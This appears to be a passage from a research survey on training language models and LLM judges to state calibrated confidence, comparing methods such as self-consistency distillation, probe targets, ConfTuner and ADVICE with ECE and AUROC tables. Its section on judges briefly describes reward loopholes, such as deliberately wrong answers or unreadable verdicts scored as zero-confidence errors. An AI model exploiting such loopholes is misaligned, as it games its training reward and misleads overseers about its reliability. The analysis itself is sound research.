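In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) had Gemma 3 4B answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The target confidence for each question depended on how many of the ten answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli registered the plan in advance, including which results would end the project.

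This target depends on how many of the ten answers are correct, so computing it requires an answer key. Despite the paper's title, that is different from sampling agreement. If all ten answers are the same and wrong, agreement is 100% but the target is 5%. Cacioli reports that the ten-sample signal predicts correctness almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999, but this signal also relies on the answer key, so it can't be computed for a new question whose answer is unknown.

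The registered experiment failed. As planned, the training set included only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it wrong answers. On 963 of these, all ten answers were right, so the target confidence was 95%. The filter removed all 729 questions that the model never got right, the only examples with a target of 5%. The model learned to state high confidence on every question. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the plan, the project should have stopped there.

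Cacioli then removed the filter and trained again on all 2,000 questions. AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same targets in random order stayed at 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets and not from practice with the format. But accuracy again dropped by 7.5 points. The model also used practically only two numbers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right |
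|---|---|---|
| 5% | 494 | 22.3% |
| 95% | 498 | 77.1% |

This gives an ECE of about 0.18, although average confidence is almost equal to accuracy. A recalibration map could replace the two numbers with 22% and 77%. Cacioli stresses that the second result is exploratory and needs replication. It covers one small model, and the plan changed after the first result was known.

### Copying a number from hidden states

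Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, took the target from a linear probe on the model's hidden states. As in the experiments on judges, the probe learned from labelled answers to estimate whether an answer was right, but here it was only needed during training:

1. A reasoning model answers each trivia question 20 times, and the probe scores each reply.
2. The probe's score replaces the confidence the model had stated, both at the end and wherever the reasoning mentions one.
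3. Another model discards replies whose wording no longer fits the number, such as "definitely true" next to 35%.
4. The researchers fine-tune the base version of the model on 10,000 of these replies.

They also trained models on two other targets: the share of the 20 samples that gave the same answer and the share that were correct. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B on trivia and its average results across three other sets of factual questions.

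| Method | Trivia: ECE | AUROC | Other sets: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Isotonic map fitted on trivia | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Trained on sampling agreement | 0.063 | 0.876 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Trained on share of right samples | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Trained on probe scores | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
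| Trained on the probe's average per question | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.785 |
| *ConfTuner* | 0.048 | 0.913 | 0.125 | 0.815 |

On trivia, a simple isotonic map was as well calibrated as the best trained model. On the other question sets, the map's ECE was more than twice the trained model's. Training also improved discrimination between correct and incorrect answers, which the map can't do. Fine-tuning the model on its own replies with their original confidence numbers left the ECE on the other sets at 0.522, so the gain there came from the new numbers.

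The share of right samples estimated the model's accuracy on a question better than the probe did, but it was a worse training target. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to reproduce the probe's estimate because it comes from the hidden state, whereas some of the variation in the share of right samples can only be memorised question by question. In support of this, they combined the probe's ranking of the replies with the values from the share of right samples, and ECE on the other sets fell from 0.228 to 0.145. The reverse combination left ECE practically unchanged.

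*ConfTuner* (2025) trains a model to state its confidence without target numbers. It penalises each confidence value the model could write by the value's squared distance from the outcome, weighted by the probability the model assigns to it. The penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the value closest to its true chance of being right. In the comparison above, which rests on a single run, ConfTuner had the best AUROC on the other sets. But it trains only the final number. When a reply also mentioned a confidence in its reasoning, that number differed from the final one by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the model trained on probe scores.

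### Confidence that depends on the answer

If a model states the same confidence whichever answer it gives to a question, that confidence reflects only the question and can't be used to distinguish good answers from bad ones. In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) suspected that this is a main cause of overconfidence. They had Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B generate up to 30 answers per question and found that the models' confidence distributions were mostly very similar across answers. Some of this similarity may be appropriate, since two wrong answers to a question should both get low confidence.

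One method for tying confidence more closely to correctness takes trivia questions that a model answered correctly and pairs each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. The training objective has four parts. The first preserves the model's ability to give the right answer, and the second pushes the confidence distributions for right and wrong answers apart. The third requires the average confidence in right answers to exceed that in wrong answers by a set margin, and the fourth requires the two averages to add up to 1.

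These conditions do not ensure that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A model that gave every right answer 0.8 and every wrong one 0.2 would meet the last condition, and would also meet the margin if that were 0.6 or less, yet its answers at 0.8 would be right every time. Calibration therefore has to be checked by experiment. The table gives ECE and AUROC in percent on trivia and on MMLU, a set of exam questions not used in training.

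| Model | Method | Trivia: ECE | AUROC | MMLU: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained | 16.9 | 56.2 | 26.9 | 50.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | *ConfTuner* | 5.2 | 66.3 | 13.9 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ADVICE | 10.4 | 77.0 | 8.6 | 69.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Untrained | 32.8 | 51.6 | 35.3 | 51.5 |
| Mistral-7B | *ConfTuner* | 8.1 | 80.3 | 36.0 | 70.8 |
| Mistral-7B | ADVICE | 14.5 | 74.7 | 28.7 | 62.7 |
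| Gemma-2-9B | Untrained | 21.9 | 52.7 | 21.0 | 50.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | *ConfTuner* | 5.7 | 82.7 | 11.0 | 75.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | ADVICE | 6.2 | 77.4 | 5.6 | 65.9 |

ADVICE had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than ConfTuner on MMLU for all three models, while ConfTuner had the lower ECE on trivia. ADVICE was better than ConfTuner at separating correct from incorrect answers only for Llama. The results show that confidence can become more sensitive to the answer. But insensitivity may not have been the main problem, because ConfTuner doesn't target it and did about as well.

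Seo and colleagues kept only questions that the model could mostly answer, as Cacioli did in the first attempt. But they also added a wrong answer to each question, which gave the model examples of when to state low confidence.

### Judges trained to state a probability

Judges are usually trained without any reward for the confidence they state. According to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), the dominant method gives a pairwise judge a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. This reward left Qwen2.5-7B stating 100% confidence on every answer, but it may not do the same to every judge. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, the three judges that Meta had fine-tuned were less well calibrated on JudgeBench than the models they came from, but the difference was clear only for the smallest.

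Li and colleagues train the judge to write the probability that reply B is better than reply A, optionally after some reasoning. When a pair has many human or simulated votes, the judge learns to write the share of votes for B. When a pair has only one label, reinforcement learning rewards the judge based on how well its probability matches that label, using a squared or logarithmic score. The judge can still learn the shares from single labels because, over many similar pairs, it earns the highest average reward by writing the share of labels that favor B.

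This design closes the loophole described above because a judge can't change which reply the label favours, whereas a model that answers questions can guarantee that its own answer is wrong. The judge can lower its expected penalty only by stating a more accurate probability, and its verdict depends on whether that probability is above 50%. Training therefore needs no separate bonus for correctness, and the logarithmic penalty is also safe to use.

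Even a judge that gives a verdict and a confidence in it is harder to lead astray when it must choose between two replies. If A is right with probability p, then B is right with probability 1 − p, and the average logarithmic penalty for stating the true probability is the same for both. A bonus for correctness then always favours the likelier verdict. The loophole returns if the judge can declare a tie or write something unreadable and have it scored as a wrong answer at zero confidence. The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gets −8 for an unreadable verdict, while no readable one scores below −6. (That judge also has a "calibration" reward, but it measures how close its helpfulness scores are to target scores and has nothing to do with a probability of being right.)

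The 50% floor on confidence in a choice between two replies is a problem for methods that set the target confidence from a model's accuracy over repeated samples. When a model can't answer a trivia question, typically none of ten sampled answers is right, and 5% is a sensible target. A judge that guesses between two replies is right about five times in ten. If it is right only once in ten, it systematically prefers the worse reply, and a target of 10% confidence in that verdict would be below the floor. The target has to be the probability that a particular reply, A or B, is better, and training then changes the verdict as well as the confidence.

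The closest evidence from question answering comes from Xi and colleagues, who used four-option MMLU questions, where lucky guesses are also common. Training on the share of sampled answers that were correct raised Qwen3-14B's ECE from 0.085 to 0.109, while training on probe scores lowered it to 0.023. The researchers doubt that guessing explains the difference. When the model chose the same wrong answer in every order of the options, all the confidence measures stayed high, averaging 0.65 to 0.89. A judge with a stable bias would probably also remain confident in such errors after training.

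Disputed labels also complicate training. When 70% of raters prefer A, a judge trained on single votes should learn to state 70%, but one trained on the majority vote of five raters should state 84%. If a random 10% of the labels in an answer key are wrong, the judge scores best by stating 90% for a verdict that is certainly right. If the labels share a bias, for example towards longer replies, the judge learns to be confident in that bias, and a test with labels from the same source will not reveal it.

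On human data, Li and colleagues checked their trained judges only against majority votes, which can't show whether the probabilities match how people split.

### Trained probabilities that the judge does not write

Calibrated Decision Rewards, Agnihotri and Kapoor's method, gets a judge's confidence from an added output layer instead of asking the judge to state it, although the method sounds like RLCR for judges. The judge receives a question such as "is the final answer correct?" and writes no text. The added layer is trained to turn the model's last hidden state into a probability for each option. Agnihotri and Kapoor average these probabilities over both orders of the options and correct them with a Platt map fitted on 1,024 labelled answers.

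They then use the probability as the reward for training another model, so its calibration matters. With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, practically the same as with rewards from the answer key (76.9%). During this training, the judge's ECE was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for token probabilities from the same underlying model with the same corrections. They did not test a judge's stated confidence as a reward. Both authors work for the company that built the judge, so an independent replication would be valuable.

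On problems that Qwen3-1.7B mostly got wrong, the judge was overconfident despite the correction. It gave the answers an average probability of 28% of being correct, but 17% of them were.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also trains a model whose probabilities come from its outputs rather than from a number it writes. On RewardBench, ECE fell from 26.7% for the untrained Qwen-2.5-32B to 5.2% for the best trained version, while accuracy rose from 69.6% to 90.9%. If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, and if accuracy and ECE were measured against the same labels, average confidence was about 96% before and after training. Calibration would then have improved only because the model was right more often.
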